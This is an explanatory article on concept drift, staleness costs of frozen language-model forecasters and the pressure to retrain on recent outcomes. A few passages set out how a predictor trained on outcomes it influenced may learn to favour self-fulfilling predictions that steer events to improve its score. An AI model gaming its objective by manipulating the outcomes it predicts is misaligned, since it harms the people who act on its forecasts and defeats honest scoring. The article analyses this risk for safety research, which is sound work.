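# Concept drift and the pressure to train deployed predictors on fresh outcomes

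## What is concept drift, and why does it matter for the safety of a predictor?

Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs a machine-learned predictor receives, in the outcomes it has to predict, or in the relation between the two. It affects a spam filter when spammers change their wording, and a model of house prices when interest rates rise. A predictor trained on last year's data still relies on last year's patterns, so it usually becomes less accurate. The common remedy is to retrain it on recent data.

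Concept drift matters for AI safety because the recent data used to retrain a predictor can contain the effects of its own predictions. Some researchers hope to get useful work from powerful AI systems by building them as predictors, which only report what is likely, rather than as agents, which act to bring things about. But people act on predictions. A bank that sees a forecast of default may charge the applicant more interest, and the higher payments may then cause the default. If the bank retrains its model on that loan, the model learns partly from its own effect. The worry is that such training could come to favour predictions that change events over predictions that only describe them.

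### Predictors and how to score them

A predictor is a model that takes some evidence, X, and outputs a probability or value for something not yet known, Y. Its developers judge it by its accuracy. Weather models and credit-scoring models are familiar examples. Language models can also predict news events. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events.

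The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which goes back to a three-page article by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form it is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier's original version also adds the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

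Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. No other forecast does better than 70%, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Brier wanted one because forecasters under other schemes could "play the system" by choosing whichever forecast would score best. He thought a good scheme should influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way".

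The arithmetic depends on the chance of rain staying at 70% whatever the forecaster announces. That is a safe assumption for rain, but a public forecast of a bank run can start one. When the announcement changes the probability, the honest report may no longer have the best expected score.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Its stale knowledge consists of facts in its weights that were true or complete at that date but no longer are. The AI company Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its Claude models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoffs.

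A model can still be in use long after its cutoff. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of September 1, 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, and a cutoff of February 2025 for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still on sale. Anyone who asked Haiku 4.5 about current affairs that September without supplying newer documents was relying on information about a year and a half old.

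The date is also less exact than it looks. Anthropic's support page gives July 2025 for the same Haiku 4.5, presumably because the last month in the training data differs from the last month of reliable knowledge. *Dated Data* (2024) introduces the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a given source matches, and finds that it can differ drastically from the reported cutoff, especially in newer models. This is partly because the contents of web crawls do not match the crawls' dates. A person asking for tax advice might therefore get the 2022 rules from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from the outside, lists the developer's date for Claude Sonnet 4 as January 2025, the model's own answer when asked as April 2024, and two measured boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024.

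### What can drift

The term "concept drift" comes from research on programs that learn from a stream of examples. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) used it for concepts that change while a program is learning them. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes algorithms that keep a window of recent, trusted examples and reuse old concepts when earlier conditions return.

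The standard definition is short. Concept drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between them:

P_t₀(X, Y) ≠ P_t₁(X, Y)

The joint distribution records how often each combination of evidence and outcome occurs. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates three ways it can change, using the example of a reader who is looking for a flat and wants a filter to pick out relevant property news. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes but the same articles stay relevant. This changes P(X), the distribution of inputs. If a crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday lets, a larger share of the articles is relevant. This changes P(Y), the base rate of the outcome. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles that were relevant last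 week no longer are. This changes P(Y|X), the relation between the available evidence and the outcome, which we can call the outcome mapping.

A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which Gama and colleagues call real drift, makes the learned rule wrong. This can happen while the inputs look exactly as before, and a developer who watches only the inputs will then miss it. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), detecting real drift typically takes labelled data, meaning cases for which the right answer is known. For a model that forecasts events, the right answers are the outcomes of those events, which is why developers want fresh outcomes.

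The three kinds of change are linked. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y)/P(X), so a new base rate usually shifts the outcome mapping as well. Suppose dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If it rains on 30% of days, dark clouds mean a 63% chance of rain. In a wetter season, with rain on half of all days, the same clouds mean an 80% chance. A change in P(X) can also cause harm, even when the outcome mapping stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned to detect cars from sunny-day pictures only. What counts as a car is the same in snow, but the model may miss cars there because it was never trained on snowy pictures.

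Barboza and colleagues also object that the definition doesn't specify which part of the underlying process changed. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to get a certain treatment and less likely to recover. If a hospital's patients become sicker over the years, the statistical link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before. The definition counts this as drift, without distinguishing it from a change in how well the treatment works.

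For safety, the most important cause of drift is the predictor itself. Performative drift is caused by the predictor's own deployed predictions, while exogenous drift has other causes, such as an ageing population or a new law. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call the exogenous kind "intrinsic". In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, they point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish the two kinds, and that a system may well have both at once.

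Drift also differs in its timing. It is abrupt when one pattern suddenly replaces another, for example when a factory swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. It is gradual when the change takes a while, as when the old sensor slowly wears out, or a reader's interest moves from flats to holiday homes with some going back and forth. (Specialists often reserve "gradual" for the back-and-forth and call the slow wear "incremental".) It is recurring when old patterns return, as on public transport, where weekday crowds give way to weekend crowds and then come back. All of these are hard to recognise from a single failed prediction, which, as Schlimmer and Granger had already noted, might be noise. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance should expect it not to happen three times in ten.

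### Frozen, retrained and continuously trained predictors

A frozen predictor keeps the same weights after deployment. Its developer can still give it new documents to read along with each question, but these don't change what it learned in training.

A developer who retrains periodically replaces one frozen model with a newer one. Anthropic's releases in 2026 follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a June 9 release date and a January cutoff for that model. The model's successor came out less than three months later, with a cutoff five months more recent.

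Gama and colleagues describe continuous training as a cycle in which the model predicts, the true outcome arrives after some delay, and the developer's system computes the loss and uses the example to update the model before the next prediction. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies this cycle to language-model agents. The system stores each prediction about a real event with the steps that led to it, waits for the event to resolve, fills in the reward, and updates the weights. Three open-source agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

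For safety, which outcomes a developer trains on matters more than how often the developer retrains. Offline training uses outcomes that were settled before the model made its prediction, or that its prediction could not have affected. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster offline. The model saw only information from before each event and was rewarded based on how the event turned out. Its Brier score improved by 27% over the untrained version. Online training means repeatedly training a deployed model on the outcomes of events it has predicted. (Data-stream researchers instead call training offline whenever all the data are available before it starts.) Periodic retraining can be offline or online. Even a new model that has made no predictions may learn from outcomes that its predecessor's forecasts helped to produce.

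### From drift to influence

The argument that connects concept drift to the safety of predictors has six steps.

1. The world changes.
2. A frozen predictor therefore loses accuracy.
3. Users and competitors reward accuracy.
4. Developers respond by training on recent outcomes.
5. Published predictions affected some of those outcomes.
6. Training can then favour predictions that change events.

Any of the six claims could be false. The first five are empirical and may be true for some kinds of question but not others. The sixth is a mainly conceptual claim about what a training procedure would favour if the others held.

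The world changes, but not necessarily in the respects a given predictor depends on. Gama and colleagues state flatly that a model's accuracy will degrade without some way to adapt, but the size of the loss has to be measured, and a small one would create little pressure to do anything. The reward for accuracy is easier to see. Afifi and colleagues present their forecaster as ahead of every frontier model they tested, based on a score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 over 265 questions. That margin is too thin to tell us much about which model forecasts better, but the claim shows that developers compete on accuracy. The same paper also advertises running costs of about 5% of its rival's, and some customers will care more about that.

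Competition on accuracy does not by itself lead developers to train on live outcomes. The Polymarket forecaster and the one in *Future-as-Label* both learned from questions already settled. If a model can learn enough from old questions, or if current documents make up for its old weights, its developer can stay competitive without training on live outcomes.

Whether predictions affect outcomes depends on their subject and on who reads them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. A hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so that the patient dies as predicted. Such feedback is much less common in weather prediction, and a forecast that nobody reads has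 no effect. Even an influential forecast can distort training only through an influence channel, a route by which its effect on the event reaches the data or score used to train the predictor.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe that a system judged on accuracy can improve either by predicting better or by making its subject easier to predict. They distinguish three conditions. An incentive to influence events is present if doing so would improve the score, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner actually does it. In their small artificial environments, ordinary training generally left the incentive hidden, but adding an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best could reveal it without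 changing how they were scored. They describe offline training as a common way to keep such incentives hidden, but "potentially brittle" where practitioners do not understand what might reveal them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictive models safely, cautions that offline training does not guarantee that a model will ignore the influence of its own predictions. A model's predictions cannot have affected the historical data it was trained on, so training pushes it neither to account for that influence nor to ignore it. What it does once people act on its predictions depends on how it generalises. The worry is that the model will look for a fixed point, a prediction that is accurate once its own effect is counted. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall could prompt the selling that makes it fall. The same question may have several fixed points,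 and the most predictable one may not be good for anyone.

Training a model to reproduce the distribution of what it observes does not push it towards whichever self-fulfilling prediction is easier to get right. Suppose the model gives one such prediction 70% of the time and another 30%. Events then follow in the same proportions, so the distribution it has to match is the one it already produces. An online essay, *Predictors as Agents*, had argued that a powerful predictor would choose the self-fulfilling prediction, or fixed point, on which it scored best, but its author later withdrew the argument for this reason. Forecasters that learn by reinforcement from a Brier reward, as the Polymarket model does, follow a different rule, so this reasoning may not apply to them.

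## How much accuracy does a frozen predictor lose?

A developer has a reason to retrain a frozen predictor only if a newer version would do better on today's questions. The size of that improvement is the old model's staleness cost:

staleness cost = L(old model, current data) − L(refreshed model, current data)

L is the average loss, for example the Brier score, so a positive result means the old model does worse. Both models answer the same questions and should have the same design and size, so that they differ only in how recent their training data are.

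Tracking one frozen model's accuracy over time is easier than comparing it with a refreshed model, but it doesn't isolate the loss caused by staleness, because later questions may be harder. Suppose a frozen model's Brier score worsens from 0.18 on questions from 2024 to 0.22 on questions from 2026. If a refreshed model scores 0.21 on the 2026 questions, staleness accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.04 difference, and the other 0.03 would remain after retraining.

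A frozen model can be more accurate on newer questions than on older ones. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated material, with fixed weights and no web access. Accuracy was lower for later years when the models had to identify which papers a scientific text cites, but higher for later years on questions about news from 2007 to 2020. Most of the material was years older than the models, so these trends probably reflect differences in the questions, or in how well the training data cover each year, more than the models' age.

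### Daily Oracle

The best-known concern about ageing forecasters is based on a curve of this kind from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025). The paper introduces Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into forecasting questions. The analysis covers 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024: 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice with four options. For each day, the system picks six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR. Language models then write questions that each article answers, such as where officials will report the second known US human case of bird flu, and discard those that fail a quality check.

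That check is imperfect. Four people reviewed 60 of the questions, and their joint verdict matched the language model's keep-or-drop decision on 85% of them. But the reviewers hardly agreed with one another on whether a question was unanswerable before its article came out, which a forecasting question must be.

Dai and colleagues tested eight models under three conditions:

- **No documents.** The model sees only the question.
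- **Retrieved articles.** The model also sees up to five articles found by keyword search, all published before the question's resolution date.
- **The source article.** The model sees the article from which the question came, so it only has to find the answer in the text.

Without documents, average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74% over the five years, a drop of 13.94 percentage points, or 21.55% of the starting level. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a drop of 6.61 points, or 11.33%. The paper's headline figures are the relative drops, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. By the end, the average model did little better on true/false questions than the 50% expected from guessing. Its multiple-choice accuracy was still far above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the wrong options, which a language model wrote,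 were often implausible.

The yearly figures for the two strongest models depend heavily on the type of question. The last two columns give the average relative year-over-year change for questions resolved before and after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Model and question type | Cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Yearly change before cutoff | Yearly change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
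| GPT-4, true/false | Apr 2023 | 69.68% | 60.36% | 60.54% | 56.90% | −5.83% | −1.96% |
| GPT-4, multiple-choice | Apr 2023 | 70.60% | 66.76% | 56.36% | 51.63% | −4.23% | −18.54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true/false | Apr 2024 | 81.21% | 78.05% | 74.38% | 64.29% | −4.77% | −12.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice | Apr 2024 | 76.86% | 74.32% | 69.37% | 61.84% | −6.26% | −11.78% |

Dai and colleagues give cutoffs for five of the eight models, which makes ten combinations of model and question type. Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of them and more slowly in four. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell more than four times as fast after its cutoff as before, but its decline on true/false questions slowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of decline roughly doubled on multiple-choice questions and more than doubled on true/false ones.

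Retrieved articles helped some models. Mixtral 8x7B became more accurate as the researchers gave it access to newer articles, and its accuracy dropped at the date when the articles ended. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its knowledge cutoff than with no articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with retrieved articles, probably because it already knew a good deal and irrelevant articles distracted it. Accuracy still declined over the years whichever articles the models received.

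The decline also appeared in most models when they had the source article. With the article, accuracy was around 90%, which shows that the questions are answerable, but it fell gradually for later articles.

### Does the decline show that models need retraining?

Dai and colleagues argue that a model given the answer does not lack information, so any remaining decline in accuracy must mean that its internal representation of language is out of date. They therefore call for continued pretraining, which is further training on newer text.

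The inference is too quick, because later articles might be harder to read, or the questions about them might be harder. The question-writing process did change at least once, when the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o after September 2024. That change came too late to explain most of the decline, but it shows that a question's date can reflect how the question was written as well as the age of the model answering it.

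*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) had earlier tested the same idea with a refreshed model for comparison. It trained one language model on news up to the end of 2008 and another on news up to the end of 2009. Both then answered 10,000 questions about articles from 2009, with the article supplied. Both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, so the older model lost no measurable accuracy on this task by being out of date. This result counts against the claim that outdated representations must hurt a model that has the relevant text. However, the gap was only one year and the models were weak by today's standards, so a larger gap might still matter.

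The Daily Oracle curves also fit poorly with ageing as the only cause because accuracy was already falling on questions resolved before the models' cutoffs, whose outcomes the models could have read about in training. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training data contain less text about the most recent months. That is plausible, since people keep writing about an event for years. If it is right, a refreshed model would do better. But the curve would look the same if later questions were harder, and refreshing the model would not fix that.

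Accuracy also began to fall faster in all the models at about the same time, September 2021, especially on multiple-choice questions. If the cause were only that each model had passed its own training cutoff, the faster decline should start at a different date for each. Dai and colleagues propose that many training collections contain too much text from before September 2021, or that websites began to block the programs that collect training data. Both explanations concern the available training data, and newer data might only partly fix the problem. A run of harder questions would again produce the same pattern.

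Refusals made the measured decline larger, because Dai and colleagues counted it as an error when a model answered that it could not predict the future. Mixtral refused to answer 14% to 28% of true/false questions when given no documents, which helps to explain why its accuracy in 2024 was only 36%, well below guessing. Between 2020 and 2024, the average yearly accuracy of all eight models on true/false questions fell by 11.9 points, or by 9.5 points without Mixtral and its smaller relative Mistral 7B. Accuracy still declined when the researchers recalculated it without the refused questions, so refusals account for only part of the fall.

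Dai and colleagues also ran the models on true/false questions that people had submitted to forecasting platforms, and accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. They blame poor question quality, few early questions and a changing mix of topics. These explanations are reasonable, so the result is weak evidence of no decline. But the changing mix of topics also shows how the questions, rather than the model, can shape an accuracy curve.

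Daily Oracle does not compare an old model with a refreshed version of it on the same questions, but the published figures allow a rough substitute. For most of 2023, GPT-4 was past its training cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not. Between 2022 and 2023, GPT-4 lost 10.4 points on multiple-choice questions while Claude lost 5.0, which suggests that being out of date lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 5 points. On true/false questions, however, GPT-4 gained 0.2 points while Claude lost 3.7, which suggests no such loss. The two models also come from different companies and differ in many ways besides age.

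### Remembered outcomes

Comparing models on either side of a cutoff has a further problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data may have covered the events of 2023, in which case its answers came partly from that data, an advantage a real forecaster never has.

A frozen predictor can lose a lot of accuracy. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 on the same questions. On questions resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek lost this advantage, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. Telling the models to ignore everything after a given date closed only 48% of the gap in performance between remembered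 and unknown outcomes.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, shows the same effect in accuracy. In one set of results without documents, excluding 65 cases whose question opened before the model's cutoff reduced accuracy from 69.2% to 52.7%. Much of the accuracy in the first figure may never have been forecasting ability, so someone who compared the two figures as "before" and "after" could mistake the difference for a steep decline.

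Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a forecast's score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model this memory as a pull from the honest forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose an event happened and the honest forecast was 60%, for a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A model pulled halfway from 60% to 100% forecasts 80% and scores 0.04, which is three quarters less error.

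Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of scoring can separate this help from the real benefits of recent knowledge. On questions resolved before the cutoff, a tester sees only one quantity:

observed loss = honest loss − help from remembered outcomes

If a model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, the difference of 0.08 might come entirely from the model remembering outcomes, entirely from its knowledge going stale, or from both. More questions would make the two averages more precise but would not separate these causes. To do that, the tester needs outside information, such as the results of a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

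For a forecaster, the "current data" in the definition of staleness cost must be questions that resolve after the refreshed model's cutoff as well as the frozen model's. Otherwise the refreshed model gets credit for answers that were in its training data.

### Old models against refreshed ones

Direct comparisons exist for language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity is better. A model with 30% higher perplexity than another gives the actual words about 23% less probability, on geometric average.

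In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues set out the basic method, which is to train two models of the same design on equal amounts of text and compare their perplexity month by month. Tracking one model's raw perplexity over time would mislead, because some months contain longer documents, which are harder to predict. The older model's training data ended in September 2017, and the newer model's included text from 2018 and 2019, the test period. The older model's perplexity was 6.3% higher on one collection of news, 7.9% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened over the two years.

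These figures may overstate what a developer could gain, because the newer model had trained on documents from the whole test period. When it predicted an article from January 2018, it had already learned from text written in 2019, which is impossible for a deployed model.

The older model fell behind fastest on proper names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity overall but fell behind at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller, more recent model beat it. On 438 questions about who held which government post in 2019, with no documents supplied, accuracy dropped substantially as the training cutoff moved further into the past.

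A year later, *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) released a series of models for Twitter, each updated with another three months of tweets. On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, the model from early 2020 had a perplexity of 5.140, 15% higher than the 4.463 of the model updated through that quarter. (The paper used a variant of perplexity suited to models that fill in missing words.) The older model's perplexity was also 13.7% higher on these tweets than on tweets from early 2020. In this case, that rise is close to the increase due to staleness, because tweets from the two periods were about equally hard for a model of their own time.

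The updated model had also seen about 31% more tweets, and more data helps regardless of its date. To separate the two effects, Loureiro and colleagues trained one model on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021 instead of adding tweets from the fourth. On fourth-quarter tweets, the extra third-quarter data lowered perplexity from 4.565 to 4.534, while the same number of fourth-quarter tweets lowered it to 4.463. By that estimate, about 70% of the gain came from recency and 30% from volume.

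Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The task was to summarise news articles, and the tests started in March 2012. The older model's perplexity was about 30% higher on future months, with a widening gap. This is the comparison that Daily Oracle lacks, and it supports the view that a frozen model falls behind a refreshed one. (The paper's main concern is whether a developer could instead extrapolate a model's weights into the future, which did not work reliably.)

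The 30% figure is hard to apply to forecasting, however. The experiments used T5, an older family of models, with 70 million to 770 million parameters. The frozen model learned its task from a single month of articles while the updated one kept receiving more, and no control separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer data. A model trained on decades of text might lose much less by missing the next few years. Perplexity on a summary also depends on names and phrasing that may be irrelevant to whether an event will happen.

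Thomas and colleagues removed the difference in volume. They trained separate models of 411 million parameters on web text from each year, with about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) apiece, and tested every model on every year. Their measure is the staleness cost itself. If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, they report

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year in all three text collections. It was also larger for an old model on new text, which is always the situation in deployment, than for a new model on old text.

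Part of this drift came from how the data were gathered. The mix of subjects changed most in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage and the number of websites doubled or tripled. Because of that expansion, a model trained on 2016 text would do worse on 2017 text even if the world and its language had not changed.

The loss of accuracy also varies by subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 successive releases of Common Crawl, from 2013 to 2024. Mixing in older data made the models worse on fast-changing material such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It helped on mathematics and on the documentation of NumPy, a more stable library. Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave models further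 training on papers from different years. Training on the most recent year always gave the best results on the next year's biomedical papers, but it did so in only 12 of 18 cases for papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing.

One experiment by Thomas and colleagues measures accuracy and comes closer to the choice facing someone who trains a predictor on outcomes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify the underlying cause of a software vulnerability from its description, using a fixed number of labelled examples drawn either from the latest year alone or from all years up to and including it. Training on the latest year alone gave better accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities in every test, by 2.63 points on average. The gain is modest, and it cannot come from having more data, because both training sets were the same size. The set drawn from all years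 included some recent examples, so a model trained only on old ones might have lost more.

### Predictors outside language

Recent data also matters for predictors that never handle text, though it does not always help. *StreamTab* (2026) describes a system that predicts which members of a network will interact next, for example who will email whom. The system uses a model for tabular data that makes each prediction from labelled examples supplied as input. One version kept the same examples throughout the test, and the other periodically replaced them with newer ones. Both versions kept everything else up to date, including running statistics about the network.

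Newer examples improved the results in ten of twelve comparisons. On data from online courses and Enron emails, the version with fixed examples fell further behind over time. On a network of messages, both versions improved over time, but the refreshed one stayed ahead. Measuring the fixed version alone would have shown no decline there, even though its older examples made its results worse than they would have been with newer ones.

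A refresh can also make a predictor worse. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports tests of a commercial recommendation system over 28 days. One standard design scored 0.7852 (higher is better) with a component that was pretrained once and then frozen. Refreshing that component daily lowered the score to 0.7837. According to the paper, the daily refresh and the adaptation to the task updated the same parameters and undid each other's changes. A new design that kept the two separate scored 0.7867 with daily refreshes.

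The formula gives the frozen component in the standard design a negative staleness cost. Its knowledge was presumably still ageing, but this way of refreshing it did more harm than the ageing. A measured staleness cost therefore depends on the method of updating as well as on the model and the subject. The differences here are also tiny, as one might expect over four weeks.

### Current models forecasting events

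Zhang and Stadie's test of event forecasts by recent language models is the closest to a fair one. They scored five flagship models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read the outcomes. To account for difficulty, they compared each model's Brier score with the crowd forecast's score on the same question. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

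Four of the five models did worse against the crowd on the later half, with gaps of up to 0.061. Since memory cannot explain this, Zhang and Stadie attribute it to the models' knowledge becoming outdated, whereas the crowd keeps reading the news.

However, this comparison is with a crowd, not a retrained version of the same model. Later questions might suit people better than language models for reasons unrelated to recent knowledge, and retraining would not close that part of the gap. The gaps also depend on the months chosen, since all five shrank sharply when the researchers scored the models over one common period. The figure of 0.061 is therefore better read as a sign that staleness may reduce accuracy substantially than as an estimate of the loss.

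None of these studies compares an old event forecaster with an updated version of the same model on questions whose outcomes neither could have seen. A developer with both versions and a few months of new questions could run this test. Even a small loss of accuracy could affect what developers do, because a loss of 0.005 from staleness would exceed a lead as small as the Polymarket forecaster's.

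## Have the facts gone stale, or has the link between evidence and outcome changed?

An old model can lose accuracy because its knowledge is out of date or because the link between evidence and outcome has changed, so that the same evidence now leads to a different result. The accuracy lost as a model ages combines both effects, but they need different remedies. A document can supply a missing fact, but to learn a changed link, a model needs cases with known outcomes from after the change, or an explanation of what changed.

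The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, illustrates both problems. Kevin Warsh had been its chairman for five months by October 28, 2026, according to its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). A model whose training data end in early 2025 would probably name his predecessor, Jerome Powell, and one sentence in the prompt could correct it. But that sentence would not show whether the committee that sets interest rates responds to inflation under Warsh as it did under Powell. To learn that, a forecaster has to watch what the committee does or find a credible account of how it now decides.

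### A worked example

Suppose a central bank decides at each meeting whether to raise interest rates. For years it has raised them at 80% of the meetings that follow a high inflation reading and 10% of those that follow a low one. Half of all readings are high.

If an event has a true probability p and a model forecasts f, the model's expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have, because the event is uncertain. The second is the extra loss from forecasting the wrong probability.

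In the first case, the model's knowledge is stale. The latest reading is high, but the model has only an older, low one, so it forecasts a 10% chance of a rise when the true chance is 80%. Its extra loss is (0.1 − 0.8)² = 0.49. If the model detects that its reading is out of date, it can forecast the overall average of 45% and reduce the extra loss to 0.12. Given the latest reading, it forecasts 80% and has no extra loss.

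Now suppose the bank becomes more tolerant of inflation and raises rates after only 40% of high readings. A model with the latest reading and the old mapping still forecasts 80%, which adds (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 to its loss. More inflation data would not help, because the reading is already correct and the error is in the mapping.

| Situation after a high reading | Forecast | True chance | Expected Brier score | Extra loss |
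|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank unchanged, model has the reading | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Bank unchanged, model allows for not having the reading | 45% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Bank unchanged, model relies on an old low reading | 10% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Bank changed, model has the reading but the old mapping | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Bank changed, model has the reading and the new mapping | 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 |

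In this example, relying on an old reading causes three times as much loss as relying on an old mapping, although the old reading is much easier to fix. The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to its cause. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) likewise calls the connection between a model's loss and a change in the mapping "rather vague".

### How many outcomes does it take to notice?

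Detecting that the bank has changed requires outcomes as well as inflation readings. A simple test is to take ten decisions that followed high readings and conclude that the bank has changed if it raised rates at five or fewer. A bank that still raised rates 80% of the time would meet that threshold by chance about 3% of the time, while a bank that had switched to 40% would meet it 83% of the time. Ten cases are usually enough to notice a change this large.

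Measuring the new rate takes many more than ten cases, because an estimate from ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A developer needs about 92 cases to estimate a rate of 40% to within 10 points either way with 95% confidence.

Such cases can arrive slowly. The Federal Reserve's committee meets eight times a year, but Warsh announced that one meeting in 2027 would not include a vote on rates, and he expected two such meetings in 2028. That would leave six votes in 2028. If high readings came before half of them, ten relevant cases would take more than three years to accumulate at that rate. Having so few votes also limits how well anyone can test a forecaster of these decisions. *FedSight AI* (2025), a system of language-model agents that deliberate and vote like the committee, reports 93.75% accuracy on recent meetings. That corresponds to 15 correct forecasts out of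 16, and 16 forecasts are too few to show whether the system would keep up with a change in the committee's behaviour.

Retraining on all available cases can hide the change. If rates rose in 80% of 40 old cases and 40% of ten new ones, they rose in 72% of the combined set. A model that learned this average would still overestimate the current chance of a rise by 32 percentage points. A developer who knows when the change happened can give the older cases less weight.

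### Learning from actions or from words

Something similar happened to professional forecasters after the pandemic. *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam, 2024) compares forecasters' inflation and interest rate predictions from a monthly survey to estimate how strongly they expected the Federal Reserve to respond to inflation. In September 2021, forecasters who predicted higher inflation did not predict higher rates. By June 2023, each extra point of predicted inflation went with roughly one extra point on the predicted interest rate.

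The forecasters had the inflation data. On May 12, 2021, monthly inflation excluding food and energy was reported at almost half a percentage point above expectations, the largest surprise in the sample, which began in 2014. The yield on two-year government bonds did not move, presumably because investors did not expect the Federal Reserve to respond within two years. After the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a surprise of 0.1 percentage points raised that yield by almost 0.1 percentage points on average.

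The best explanation Bauer and colleagues found was that people learned how the Federal Reserve would respond to inflation by watching it raise rates. A belief that inflation would pass doesn't seem to explain forecasters' interest rate predictions, because those who expected it to last predicted nearly the same rates as those who didn't. If investors had expected a strong but delayed response, long-term rates should have reacted to the inflation surprises of 2021, but they hardly did.

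The paper models this learning with a simple rule:

change in expected response = ω × interest-rate surprise / (inflation − target)

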